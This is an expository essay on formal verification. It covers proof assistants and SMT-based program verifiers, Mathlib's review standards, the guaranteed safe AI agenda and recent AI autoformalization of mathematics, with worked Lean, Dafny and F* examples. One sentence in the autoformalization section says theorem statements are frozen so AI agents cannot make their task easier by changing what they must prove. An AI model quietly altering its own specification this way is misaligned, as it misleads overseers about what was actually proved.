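# Formalizing mathematics and verifying software: which skills provably safe AI needs

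## Machine-checked proof and the plan for provably safe AI

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written so exactly that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians use such proofs to establish theorems beyond reasonable doubt. Software engineers use them to show that a program behaves correctly on every allowed input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Since about 2020, several AI researchers have also proposed using them to build AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety.

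In the 1920s, before there were computers, the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that could determine whether any given statement follows from the axioms. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no such procedure exists. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of a verified compiler, describes the part of Hilbert's hope that remained possible, in which a person, or now an AI, finds the proof and a machine checks it. Nicolaas de Bruijn built the first modern system of this kind, Automath, in 1967. Coq, now called Rocq, followed in 1984 and Isabelle in 1986.

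### Proof assistants and kernels

Rocq, Isabelle and the newer Lean are proof assistants, programs in which people or AIs write proofs that the machine checks step by step. The user states a theorem and then proves it with commands called tactics. For example, to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², the user can apply the induction tactic, which replaces this goal with two smaller ones, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1. For the step, the user may assume that the first n odd numbers sum to n² and must show that adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)². A tactic for algebra proves this equation.

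The tactics build a proof term, a complete and usually unreadable record of the argument. Lean and Rocq both treat a statement as a type, like the type of integers in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small component called the kernel checks a proof by checking that its term has the right type. According to the Rocq manual, users can load elaborate tactics from strangers without fear of bugs in them, because the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept an invalid one.

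The kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one its author had in mind. Lean's developers tell users to treat whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means as separate questions. They group unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones, and for both they recommend a separate tool that builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and compares its statement with a trusted copy. Even then, the user relies on the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel, the tool and its sandbox, and the human who wrote the trusted copy. These are all part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it appears to mean.

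For a program, the statement that must be right is the specification, a formula in a fixed logic that states what the program must do. Specifications are easy to get wrong. For example, a specification for sorting might require only that the output be in ascending order, which a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the elements of the input, each the same number of times.

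### Handing the formula to a solver

Another way to get a machine-checked result is to have software do most of the searching. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that automatically decides many formulas about integers, arrays and similar data. The programmer annotates a piece of code with what it may assume at the start and what it must guarantee at the end. A tool such as Dafny or Verus then turns the code and annotations into verification conditions, which are formulas whose truth implies that the code is correct. Suppose a function returns the larger of two integers a and b, and its annotation promises a result no smaller than either. One of the conditions is that if a < b, then b ≥ a and b ≥ b. The solver searches for integers that make this condition false and determines that none exist, so the programmer doesn't have to write a proof of it.

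Verification often goes less smoothly. Verus is a verification tool for the language Rust, and its *SMT solving and automation* warns that an assertion will sometimes fail even though it is true. No algorithm can prove every true formula of this sort. Z3, the solver behind both Verus and Dafny, cannot in general find the statement an induction depends on, and Verus stops it when it exceeds a resource limit. Dafny users may also find that a program verifies once, then times out after a small edit or a new release of Dafny. The programmer then has to help, perhaps by adding an intermediate assertion. In Verus, the programmer can also write a proof by induction as a recursive Rust function.

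The routes also differ in what the user must trust. Lean and Rocq check the finished proof with a small kernel, whereas a user of Dafny or Verus ordinarily relies on the solver and on the translation into verification conditions. But the routes have been converging for some time. Leonardo de Moura launched the Lean project at Microsoft Research in 2013 to combine a small trusted kernel with the convenience of SMT solvers.

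### Two communities and one tool

Formalizing mathematics means stating definitions and theorems in a proof assistant and proving the theorems there. People who do this now work mostly in Lean and build on a shared library called Mathlib, which had 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors in August 2026 (Rothgang 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). Since 2024 the field has had its own journal, the Annals of Formalized Mathematics, which publishes papers for mathematicians. Its editors regard formalization as a branch of mathematics in its own right, and the journal's *Aims and scope* excludes formalizations of known results that bring no new insight.

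The four-colour theorem, an early landmark in machine-checked proof, states that four colours suffice to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer, and readers could not check the code as they could check the text. Gonthier's *Formal Proof* (2008) describes an attempt, begun in 2000, to prove in Coq that part of the code from a later version of the proof was correct. The attempt succeeded but immediately raised doubt about whether the code's specification was correct. Gonthier saw no way to settle this except by formalizing the entire theorem, which he finished doing in 2005, in about 60,000 lines. Much of the formal proof is still program verification. Its core is a procedure that tests whether a fragment of a map is "reducible", meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. Gonthier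 proved the procedure correct once and then ran it in Coq on 633 fragments, the largest of which involve some 20 million cases each.

Program verification, the other craft, means proving that a program meets its specification on every allowed input. Its practitioners use Dafny, F* and Verus, all of which depend on solvers. For programs that share and change memory, they use tools based on separation logic. They meet at conferences such as the *38th International Conference on Computer Aided Verification* (CAV 2026), which covered hardware as well as software, and the *18th International Conference on Verified Software* (VSTTE 2026), whose case studies include operating systems and compilers.

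CompCert, a compiler for C, is a landmark in software verification. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor runs, so a compiler bug can make a program misbehave even if its source code was proved correct. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes how a team used Coq to write most of the compiler and prove it correct. As CompCert's *Context and motivations* states the theorem, if the compiler produces code without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of that code is one of the possible observable behaviours of the source program. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy such a specification, and he leaves the question of usefulness to ordinary testing. In the version he describes, the proof also didn't cover the parser, assembler or linker. The development took about three person-years and ran to about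 42,000 lines.

In 2005, the same proof assistant was used for both a famous theorem about maps and a working compiler. The two communities still share a conference, CPP. Its 2027 *Call for Papers* invites work on operating-system kernels and mathematical libraries, and lists Dafny and F* alongside Lean and Rocq. This overlap doesn't establish whether someone good at formalizing mathematics would be good at verifying software, or vice versa.

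### Guaranteed safe AI

The fullest statement of the plan to use such methods for AI safety is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), written by seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Developers currently test a model and hire people to attack it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues object that failing to find dangerous behaviour does not show that there is none, and that any inference from tests assumes the world will continue to resemble the tests. They want a quantitative guarantee instead, built from three parts.

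The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level has no world model, because the specification covers every possible world.

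The **safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable. For a robot, it may be a rule against collisions, which engineers already know how to write. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The top grade, a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context, is more a theoretical limit than a practical goal.

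The **verifier** provides the guarantee that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade such guarantees on an eleven-step scale, from none, through increasingly thorough tests and automated attacks, to a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. A formal proof is the special case in which that bound is zero. They ask for the top three grades, and the lowest of those three requires a known measure of how much remains unchecked after a finite run. Finding a proof may be very hard, but they point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one, so people need to understand the checker but not the AI system or the proof. Proof assistants rely on a small kernel for the same reason. Nobody has to prove theorems about the inside of a neural network either, because the guarantee can apply to each output separately.

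A narrower aim is to prove that AI-written code is correct. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a language model that translates C programs into Rust, a safer language. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain classes of security flaw. The world model can be very small, containing only the permitted inputs and a list of what an attacker can and cannot do. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* sketches the complete chain. A language model writes a program together with a proof, a proof assistant checks the proof, and a verified compiler in the style of CompCert produces the executable. The user then has to trust the specification and the proof checker, but not the model. Researchers use the term "vericoding" for the step in which a model writes code and a proof to meet a given formal specification.

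The term "provable safety" covers both this aim and the guaranteed safe AI family, and the people who use it want to build rather different things. Dalrymple and colleagues count seven earlier agendas as central examples of the family. In Bengio's agenda, a neural network would learn a distribution over possible theories of the world. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want hardware whose resistance to tampering follows from physics, and they want to replace neural networks with ordinary verified software where possible. Christian Szegedy proposes an automated reasoner that trains itself by translating the mathematical and computer science literature into formal language. Dalrymple's agenda became a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency. These projects differ enough that an expert who is badly needed on one might have little to do on another.

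### Two gaps

Suppose an insulin pump's program is specified never to command more than 10 units in any hour, but because of a programmer's mistake it resets the hourly counter at the wrong moment and commands 14. This error falls in the spec-implementation gap, the difference between what a program does and what its specification requires. A machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification closes this gap for every possible sequence of inputs. The proven program can still harm the patient if the motor delivers 1.3 units for each unit commanded, or if the patient is a child for whom 10 units is far too much. Both problems fall in the world-spec gap, the difference between the specification or model and the real world, and no proof closes that gap.

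Engineers can move the world-spec gap by modeling more of the system. If they add a model of the motor and prove a theorem about the insulin that reaches the patient, the proof covers more, but it still assumes that real motors behave like the model. Attackers look for such gaps, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. They also give a simple way to discount a guarantee for this kind of error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that guarantees only about 37 percent. They reply to critics who think the world is too complex to model that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model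 at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reply, but someone still has to judge whether those assumptions are true.

Gonthier faced a version of this problem in 2000, when the specification of the code came into doubt. He kept formalizing until the only statement left to trust was the four-colour theorem itself, which anyone who knows some basic topology can compare with its formal version. The pump's engineers can't do the same, because a reader can't check the statement of a theorem about insulin without knowing about pumps and patients. The plans for provable safety call for world models, verifiers and AI-written code with proofs. The two gaps affect each of these to a different degree, and the next question is whose skills each one needs.

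## Formalizing mathematics: definitions, generality and a shared library

Mathlib's reviewers ask contributors for more than a correct proof. A very small theorem is enough to show what else they want. If a and b are real numbers with a ≤ b, then their midpoint (a + b)/2 lies between them. In Lean, someone could write:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem midpoint_between (a b : ℝ) (h : a ≤ b) :
    a ≤ (a + b) / 2 ∧ (a + b) / 2 ≤ b := by
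  constructor
  · linarith
  · linarith
```

The theorem takes two real numbers, a and b, and an assumption, labelled h, that a ≤ b. Its conclusion joins two inequalities with ∧, the symbol for "and". The proof starts after the word `by`. The tactic `constructor` splits the conclusion into its two halves, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, proves each half by contradiction. For the first half, it supposes a > (a + b)/2. Doubling both sides gives 2a > a + b, and subtracting a leaves a > b, which contradicts h.

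Lean accepts this proof, but the theorem is far from ready for the library. In Lean, a `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. *Mathlib's values*, the Lean community's statement of the library's standards, includes the slogan "zero sorrys is a starting point, not an end point".

### Stating the theorem

A reviewer would probably ask why the theorem is only about real numbers. The proof uses nothing but an order and some arithmetic, so it works equally well for fractions. Mathlib's contributors try to make assumptions as weak as possible and conclusions as strong as possible. A version closer to their standards would be:

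```lean
theorem le_add_div_two_iff {K : Type*} [Field K] [LinearOrder K]
    [IsStrictOrderedRing K] {a b : K} :
    a ≤ (a + b) / 2 ↔ a ≤ b := by
  constructor <;> intro h <;> linarith
```

K stands for any type that has the properties in square brackets. Each bracket names a type class, which is a package of operations or laws. `Field` supplies addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, `LinearOrder` makes any two elements comparable, and `IsStrictOrderedRing` makes the order compatible with the arithmetic. When someone applies the theorem to fractions, Lean automatically searches the library for evidence that fractions have all three. The conclusion is also stronger, because ↔ means "if and only if", so a user can now deduce a ≤ b from a ≤ (a + b)/2. The other half of the original theorem would become a separate lemma, since reviewers often ask contributors to split theorems into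 small pieces.

The theorem can be more general still. Suppose f and g are functions with f(x) ≤ g(x) for every x. Their average lies between them, but `linarith` can't prove this, because functions don't form a field and, when two functions' graphs cross, neither function is less than or equal to the other. A different argument works: a = (a + a)/2 ≤ (a + b)/2 ≤ (b + b)/2 = b. It needs only that an inequality still holds after adding the same thing to both sides and after halving both sides. A contributor therefore has to notice which facts a proof uses, and sometimes find another proof that uses fewer.

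Mathlib is this general because people may apply one theorem many times, and they would have to prove any unnecessary assumption again each time. Its calculus therefore also covers the p-adic numbers, which number theorists use alongside the reals, and its manifolds can have infinitely many dimensions. This generality makes the library hard to read. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) mentions mathematician friends who looked up their own field in Mathlib and understood nothing, and he tells them that its builders are not trying to teach.

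### Choosing definitions

Reviewers pay the most attention to definitions, because the kernel can't check whether a definition is the one its author intended. Even familiar symbols can have unexpected meanings. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so the formula a + (b − a)/2 gives 5 as the midpoint of 5 and 3. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype linter (a program that scans code for likely mistakes) that warns about such subtractions.

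A correct definition can also be awkward to use. Introductions to type theory often define lists of length n as a separate type for each n. Joining a list of length m to one of length n then gives a list of length m + n, which the user must convert before Lean will accept it as a list of length n + m. Mathlib instead defines such a list as an ordinary list together with a proof that its length is n, so users can easily recover the ordinary list. The Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide* suggests, as a rule of thumb, avoiding types that depend on values where possible, but it also calls the choice of definition "very difficult".

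Each new definition should come with lemmas. Contributors call these the definition's API, a programmers' term for an interface. For the midpoint of a and b, the lemmas might include that swapping a and b makes no difference and that the midpoint of a and a is a. Other people can then work from the lemmas and rarely have to unfold the definition. The lemmas also test the definition, since a wrong one would probably violate at least one of them.

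### Finding, naming and placing results

A more basic problem with the midpoint theorem is that Mathlib already has it. The library defines midpoints for spaces of points such as lines and planes, and its lemma `left_le_midpoint` covers the first inequality for functions as well as numbers. A contributor who looked only for (a + b)/2 could easily miss it. Similarly, newcomers often ask whether Mathlib is missing vector spaces, which it has under the name `Module` because a vector space is a special case of a module. The tactic `exact?` can search for an existing result that proves the current goal, though it may find nothing if the library states the result differently.

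Names follow a convention so that people can guess them. The review guide gives a deliberately bad name, `inv_is_unit_times_self_eq_1`, for a lemma whose real name is `IsUnit.inv_val_mul`. Lemmas also need to go in the right file, because each file imports others and a misplaced lemma can force everyone who uses that file to load material they don't need.

### Review and maintenance

Contributors to Mathlib submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* advises them to discuss the work in the community's chat first and to keep each request small. Automated tests compile the library with the change. Anyone may then comment, experienced reviewers may recommend accepting the change, and a maintainer makes the final decision. In August 2025 Mathlib had about 30 maintainers and about 1,500 open pull requests, according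 to Baanen and colleagues.

Reviewers also improve proofs that already work. In one case, a contributor proved a result about algebras by an induction with four cases. A reviewer asked whether an existing lemma could replace the induction, and the proof shrank to three lines.

The maintainers take indefinite responsibility for the code they accept. Mathlib grew from 15,000 lines to 140,000 in its first two years (*The Lean mathematical library*, 2019) and had reached 1.9 million by August 2025. Changing one definition can break any proof that depends on it. When someone renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months, with a warning that gives the new name. Contributors also try to write proofs that will keep working when the library changes. For example, the tactic `simp` simplifies a goal using a large stock of lemmas, so its result may change when someone adds a lemma.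 If the next step is `rw`, which rewrites one specific pattern, the proof may then fail. A linter warns against using the two in this order.

Some changes affect the whole library. Mathlib once had a combined type class for each pairing of algebra and order, such as ordered groups and linearly ordered groups, and Lean had to search through a growing number of them. Yuyang Zhao separated the algebra from the order and added classes that link them, which is why the general midpoint theorem has three brackets. This cut the time Lean spent searching type classes by 20 percent and made the library compile 6 percent faster. The move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 was much larger. Volunteers ported about a million lines in ten months and left more than 5,000 notes about places where a faithful translation had not worked. About 1,500 remained in 2025.

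Type classes can also cause trouble by supplying the same structure in two ways. For example, a vector space may get its notion of nearness both from its coordinates and from a formula for distance. Even if someone proves that the two notions are equal, Lean may not treat them as interchangeable, so a theorem about one may fail to apply to the other. Contributors call this a diamond, and reviewers look for diamonds in every pull request that could create one.

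This work takes at least five skills: mathematical knowledge, choosing definitions, type theory (including type classes), searching the library, and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). People can have some of these skills without the others. Kontorovich's friends knew the mathematics but couldn't read the library. A programmer could probably do much of a refactoring like Zhao's with little idea of what a p-adic number is, but would struggle to judge whether a definition in number theory was the right one.

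### How much of the proving AI now does

In 2026, AI systems took over much of the proving. The best-known case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community effort to formalize a proof in Lean, which people expected to take years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalized a proof in 11 days. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as much as Mathlib contains, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean checked the result, and a separate tool confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib.

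People contributed little of the mathematics, apart from the published version of Wiles's argument that Claude followed. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher behind the project, gave occasional instructions, such as to finish one major theorem soon. Human work on the tools mattered more. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. It keeps a graph of theorem statements, from which agents choose what to prove next, and describes each theorem in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it. Mathlib's contributors also spend much of their time on these problems of organization and search. By November, Anthropic could repeat the formalization in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

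A proof of this size is awkward for others to handle. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, as he recounts on his blog, Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He succeeded after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Individual mathematicians can now do similar work with consumer subscriptions. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports formalizing a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours. The result has 270,000 lines, or nearly 1,900 per page. He mainly uses $200 Claude and ChatGPT accounts. He gathers the written sources and tells one AI agent to manage a team of others. Agents then state the main theorems and key lemmas in Lean and freeze these statements, so that no agent can later make its task easier by changing what it has to prove.

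AI companies also publish formal proofs alongside new mathematics. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model in October 2026, and about 45 percent of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of manuscripts with a complete Lean proof at 42 percent, and Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third. The counts probably differ because they measure different things. If each of the 290 theorems belongs to a different manuscript, about 35 percent of the manuscripts have Lean code that at least states the main result. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the one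 in the paper.

### A checked proof and a library-quality proof

These successes don't establish that AI can write code that belongs in Mathlib. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *MathlibLemma*, though on a small scale. They gave GPT-5.1 the text of 109 Mathlib files and asked it to propose small facts that mathematicians use without comment but that the library lacks. Filtering left 4,028 statements, of which the seven models they tried proved 1,506 between them. The whole process cost about 46 cents per proof.

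The team then chose six of the proved lemmas, cleaned up their names and proof style by hand, and submitted them to Mathlib. The maintainers merged three and rejected one as redundant, and the team didn't pursue the other two in time for the paper. One of the accepted lemmas states that two random variables that are equal with probability 1 have the same central moments, such as variance. Six hand-picked lemmas are too few to estimate how often Mathlib would accept AI-written work, and models have improved a lot since GPT-5.1. But all six already had valid proofs, so the remaining work was to fit them into the library by avoiding duplicates, finding the right generality, and choosing a name, a file and a maintainable style.

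The same experiment suggests that knowing the library and reasoning mathematically are separate skills in AI provers, though this may not be true of human contributors. GPT-5.1 often cited lemmas that don't exist. Goedel-Prover, a smaller model trained on Mathlib, rarely did, but it often made logical errors on abstract topics. Goedel-Prover proved 27 percent of the statements on basic topics and 8 percent on abstract ones, while GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on proved 22 percent and 19 percent.

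It is unclear how much library quality will matter once AIs also do the maintenance. A participant in the Lean community's online chat imagined a copy of Mathlib to which AIs keep adding valid but poorly written code, with proofs ten times as long as an expert's, and asked whether it would eventually collapse. In his comment on the Fermat proof, Buzzard found AI formalizations "robust enough to be built upon", which gives some reason for optimism. Tau Ceti, a library that extends Mathlib, is an attempt at a more orderly version of the idea. AIs write and review its code, while humans write the review criteria and audit the roadmaps. Mathlib itself still depends on people. Its reviewers are short of time, and many will review only code by human authors, because they see review partly as a way to teach newcomers.

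### What a mathematical library leaves out

The midpoint theorem contains no executable code. A real number can have infinitely many digits, and no program can decide for every pair of real numbers a and b whether a ≤ b. Mathlib's contributors make almost no effort to keep definitions computable, and they readily prove that something exists without giving a way to find it. The theorem also involves no memory that two parts of a program might both change, no limit on running time and no largest number. But on a processor with fixed-size integers, a + b can overflow, and the formula then gives the wrong midpoint.

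Mathlib's contributors care about speed only in the sense of how fast Lean checks the library. A bot reports benchmark changes of 5 percent or more, and contributors track down the causes much as other software engineers would. A person can become an expert contributor without ever proving anything about a program's running time, a loop or an integer overflow. Some projects do use Mathlib to verify software, including SampCert, a framework for protecting the privacy of people in a dataset. But Lean still has so little computer science that another group has started a separate library for it, *CSLib*.

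## Verifying a program with contracts and solvers: Dafny, F* and Verus

A signed 32-bit integer can hold whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Suppose a program stores a = 2,000,000,000 and b = 2,100,000,000 in two such integers and computes (a + b)/2. The true sum, 4,100,000,000, doesn't fit. On most processors it wraps around, so the stored result is 4,100,000,000 − 2³² = −194,967,296. The program then halves this and returns −97,483,648 as the midpoint of two positive numbers. The midpoint theorem is still true, but it applies to real numbers, and this program uses 32-bit integers.

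Programmers made this overflow mistake for decades in binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining range. Jon Bentley proved the binary search in his textbook *Programming Pearls* correct and then tested it. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reports that it still has the bug, and that Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had it for about nine years. The bug only appears in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more. Bentley had described the faulty line as setting m to the average of l and u, rounded down, which is true of mathematical integers but fails when l + u is too large for a 32-bit integer. Bloch concludes that programmers must test their code as well as prove it correct, but a tool that models 32-bit integers would have rejected the line.

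### Contracts and weakest preconditions

In Dafny, F* and Verus, the programmer writes a contract with a precondition (what the code may assume) and a postcondition (what it must guarantee). Logicians write a precondition P, code C and postcondition Q as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. For example, the triple {x ≤ 9} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10} is valid, where x := x + 1 adds 1 to x.

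A tool can check a triple by working backwards from the postcondition. The weakest precondition, wp(C, Q), is the least demanding condition on the starting state which guarantees that Q is true if C finishes. The triple {P} C {Q} is valid exactly when P implies wp(C, Q). (Edsger Dijkstra, who introduced weakest preconditions in 1975, also required C to finish. Here, termination is a separate check.) The rules for code without loops are short:

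- Assignment: wp(x := e, Q) is Q with e written in place of x. For the triple above, this gives x + 1 ≤ 10, which is the same as x ≤ 9.
- Sequence: wp(C₁; C₂, Q) = wp(C₁, wp(C₂, Q)). If the code adds 1 to x and then doubles it, and x must end up no larger than 10, then x must be at most 5 before the doubling and at most 4 at the start.
- Choice: wp(if B then C₁ else C₂, Q) requires wp(C₁, Q) when B is true and wp(C₂, Q) when B is false.

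Bloch's fix for the midpoint is m := a + (b − a)/2. The precondition is 0 ≤ a ≤ b and the postcondition is a ≤ m ≤ b. The assignment rule turns the postcondition into a ≤ a + (b − a)/2 ≤ b. A tool that models machine integers also requires every intermediate result to fit in 32 bits. The verification condition is therefore that, for all 32-bit a and b with 0 ≤ a ≤ b, this inequality holds and both b − a and the final sum fit in 32 bits.

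An SMT solver can prove this without help, but the proof is also easy to follow by hand. Because a is not negative, b − a lies between 0 and b, so it fits. Half of b − a, rounded down, lies between 0 and b − a. Adding a gives a number between a and b, which fits and satisfies the postcondition. With the original formula, a + b would have to fit, and it doesn't for the two numbers at the start of this section.

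The repair assumes that a is not negative. If a = −2,000,000,000 and b = 2,000,000,000, the subtraction b − a overflows, although the original formula correctly gives 0. Modelling machine arithmetic is a separate skill, and much of it is tracking which values can occur at each step of a calculation.

### Finding a loop invariant

The rules above can't handle a loop, because the tool doesn't know how many times it will run. The programmer has to supply a loop invariant, I, which is true before the loop and after each pass through it. For a loop that repeats C while B is true, the tool then generates three conditions:

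1. The precondition implies I when the loop begins.
2. If I and B are true, then wp(C, I) is true, so another pass preserves the invariant.
3. If I is true and B is false, then the postcondition is true.

Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of a method that finds the square root of N, rounded down. It starts with r = 0 and adds 1 to r while (r + 1)² ≤ N. The postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². The code and the contract are both correct, but Dafny can't verify the method by itself. When the loop ends, its test must be false, so N < (r + 1)². But Dafny keeps no other information about variables the loop changes, so it can't show that r² ≤ N.

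The missing invariant is r² ≤ N. It is true at the start because r is 0. Each pass of the loop runs only if (r + 1)² ≤ N, which is what the invariant requires after r increases by 1. When the loop ends, the invariant provides the missing half of the postcondition.

A binary search needs an invariant that is less obvious from the code. Here is a version in Dafny with the repaired midpoint:

```dafny
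newtype int32 = x: int | -0x8000_0000 <= x < 0x8000_0000

method BinarySearch(s: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int32)
  requires s.Length < 0x8000_0000
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < s.Length ==> s[i] <= s[j]
  ensures r >= 0 ==> r as int < s.Length && s[r] == key
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < s.Length ==> s[i] != key
{
  var lo: int32 := 0;
  var hi: int32 := s.Length as int32;
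  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= s.Length as int32
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < s.Length && s[i] == key ==>
      lo as int <= i < hi as int
    decreases hi - lo
  {
    var mid := lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
    if s[mid] < key {
      lo := mid + 1;
    } else if key < s[mid] {
      hi := mid;
    } else {
      return mid;
    }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The first line defines 32-bit integers, since `0x8000_0000` is 2³¹ in hexadecimal. The `requires` lines are the precondition, which limits the array's length and requires it to be sorted. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition. A result of 0 or more must be a position where the key occurs, and a negative result must mean that the key occurs nowhere. The contract has no `modifies` clause, so the method may not change the array. Without this restriction, the method could satisfy the postcondition by writing the key into the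 array and returning its position.

The second invariant, which is the idea behind the algorithm, is that if the key is in the array, it is at position `lo` or later and before position `hi`. When the loop ends, `lo` equals `hi`, so no such position exists and the method can return −1.

The `decreases` line gives a termination measure, a whole number that must get smaller on every pass but can't fall below zero. If a programmer wrote `lo := mid` instead of `lo := mid + 1`, the search could get stuck on a one-element range. The measure would stay the same, so Dafny would report an error.

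Dafny checks for overflow here only because `lo` and `hi` have the type `int32`. With Dafny's ordinary type `int`, which has no largest value, it would also accept `(lo + hi)/2`. The compiled program would then use arbitrarily large integers, so it would be correct but slower. Verus requires executable code to use Rust's fixed-size integers and checks arithmetic on them for overflow.

### What the solver does

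One branch of the search sets `lo` to `mid + 1`. To show that this branch preserves the second invariant, the tool queries the solver for a situation in which the invariant is true before the branch and false after it. In such a situation, the key would be at some position p between `lo` and `mid`. Because the array is sorted, s[p] ≤ s[mid]. The branch runs only if s[mid] < key, so s[p] < key, which contradicts the assumption that the key is at p. No such situation exists, so the solver reports that the query is unsatisfiable and the code passes.

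*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar argument through the parts of a solver, for a Verus loop that computes an upper bound on a list of numbers. One part splits the problem into cases, another does the arithmetic, and a third tracks which expressions are equal. A fourth decides which values to substitute into "for all" statements, such as that the array is sorted. This job is the hardest because there are infinitely many values to choose from.

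Most large verification projects rely on triggers to determine which values the solver substitutes into general facts. A trigger is a pattern such as `f(x)`. When `f(3)` appears during the search, the solver substitutes 3 for `x`. In the binary search, the expressions `s[p]` and `s[mid]` can prompt the solver to apply the sorting assumption to `p` and `mid`. In real queries, the solver has far more possible substitutions to choose from. The query for the short loop in *Sundance* is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds general facts about vectors and other standard constructs.

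### Dafny, F* and Verus

Dafny began at Microsoft in 2008 as a new language designed for verification. Its contracts include preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and lists of what a method may read or change, according to Microsoft's *Dafny* page. Dafny compiles to C#, Java, JavaScript, Go and Python, and its users include teams at Amazon.

Programs in Dafny, F* and Verus can also contain ghost code, which exists only for the proof and which the compiler removes. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2023), in *Verus*, use it to verify a function that computes the nth Fibonacci number in 64 bits. The precondition requires the nth number to fit, but the loop also computes all the smaller Fibonacci numbers, and the proof must show that they fit too. They fit because the sequence never decreases. Proving that takes induction, so the programmer writes the proof as a recursive ghost function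 and calls it inside the loop. Someone who has proved theorems by induction in Lean would recognize the argument, although here its purpose is to rule out an overflow.

F* puts most of its contracts into types. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached. With these types, the midpoint function and its contract take two lines:

```fstar
let midpoint (a: nat) (b: nat{a <= b}) : m: nat{a <= m /\ m <= b} =
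  a + (b - a) / 2
```

The second argument must be a natural number that is at least a, and the result must lie between a and b. These natural numbers have no upper limit, so a programmer worried about overflow would use one of F*'s machine-integer types instead. F* also records a function's effect, which is what the function may do besides returning a value. The effect `Tot` marks functions that always finish and have no side effects. Other effects allow a function to run forever, or to read and write memory.

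The main use of F* has been Project Everest, which Microsoft Research, Inria and several universities began in 2016 to verify the software behind HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The project wrote its cryptographic library, HACL*, in F* and translated it into C. The proofs show that the code uses memory safely and computes the right mathematical function. They also show that secret keys don't affect which branches the code takes or which memory addresses it reads, since an attacker could otherwise learn about a key by timing the program. Cryptography suits this approach unusually well, because published standards define what the code has to compute. F* code is now in use in the Linux kernel, Firefox and Microsoft's Hyper-V, according to Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*

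Verus verifies programs written in Rust, which many systems programmers already use. Its main advantage is how it handles memory. If a program has a sorted list p and changes another list q that shares memory with it, p may no longer be sorted. In Dafny, the programmer must say which objects a method may change, and the solver must reason about a model of memory. Rust's compiler prevents most of this sharing. Every value has one owner, and at any time other code may borrow it through either any number of read-only references or a single reference that allows changes. Verus relies on the compiler's check, so its formulas can treat p and q as separate values and leave memory out.

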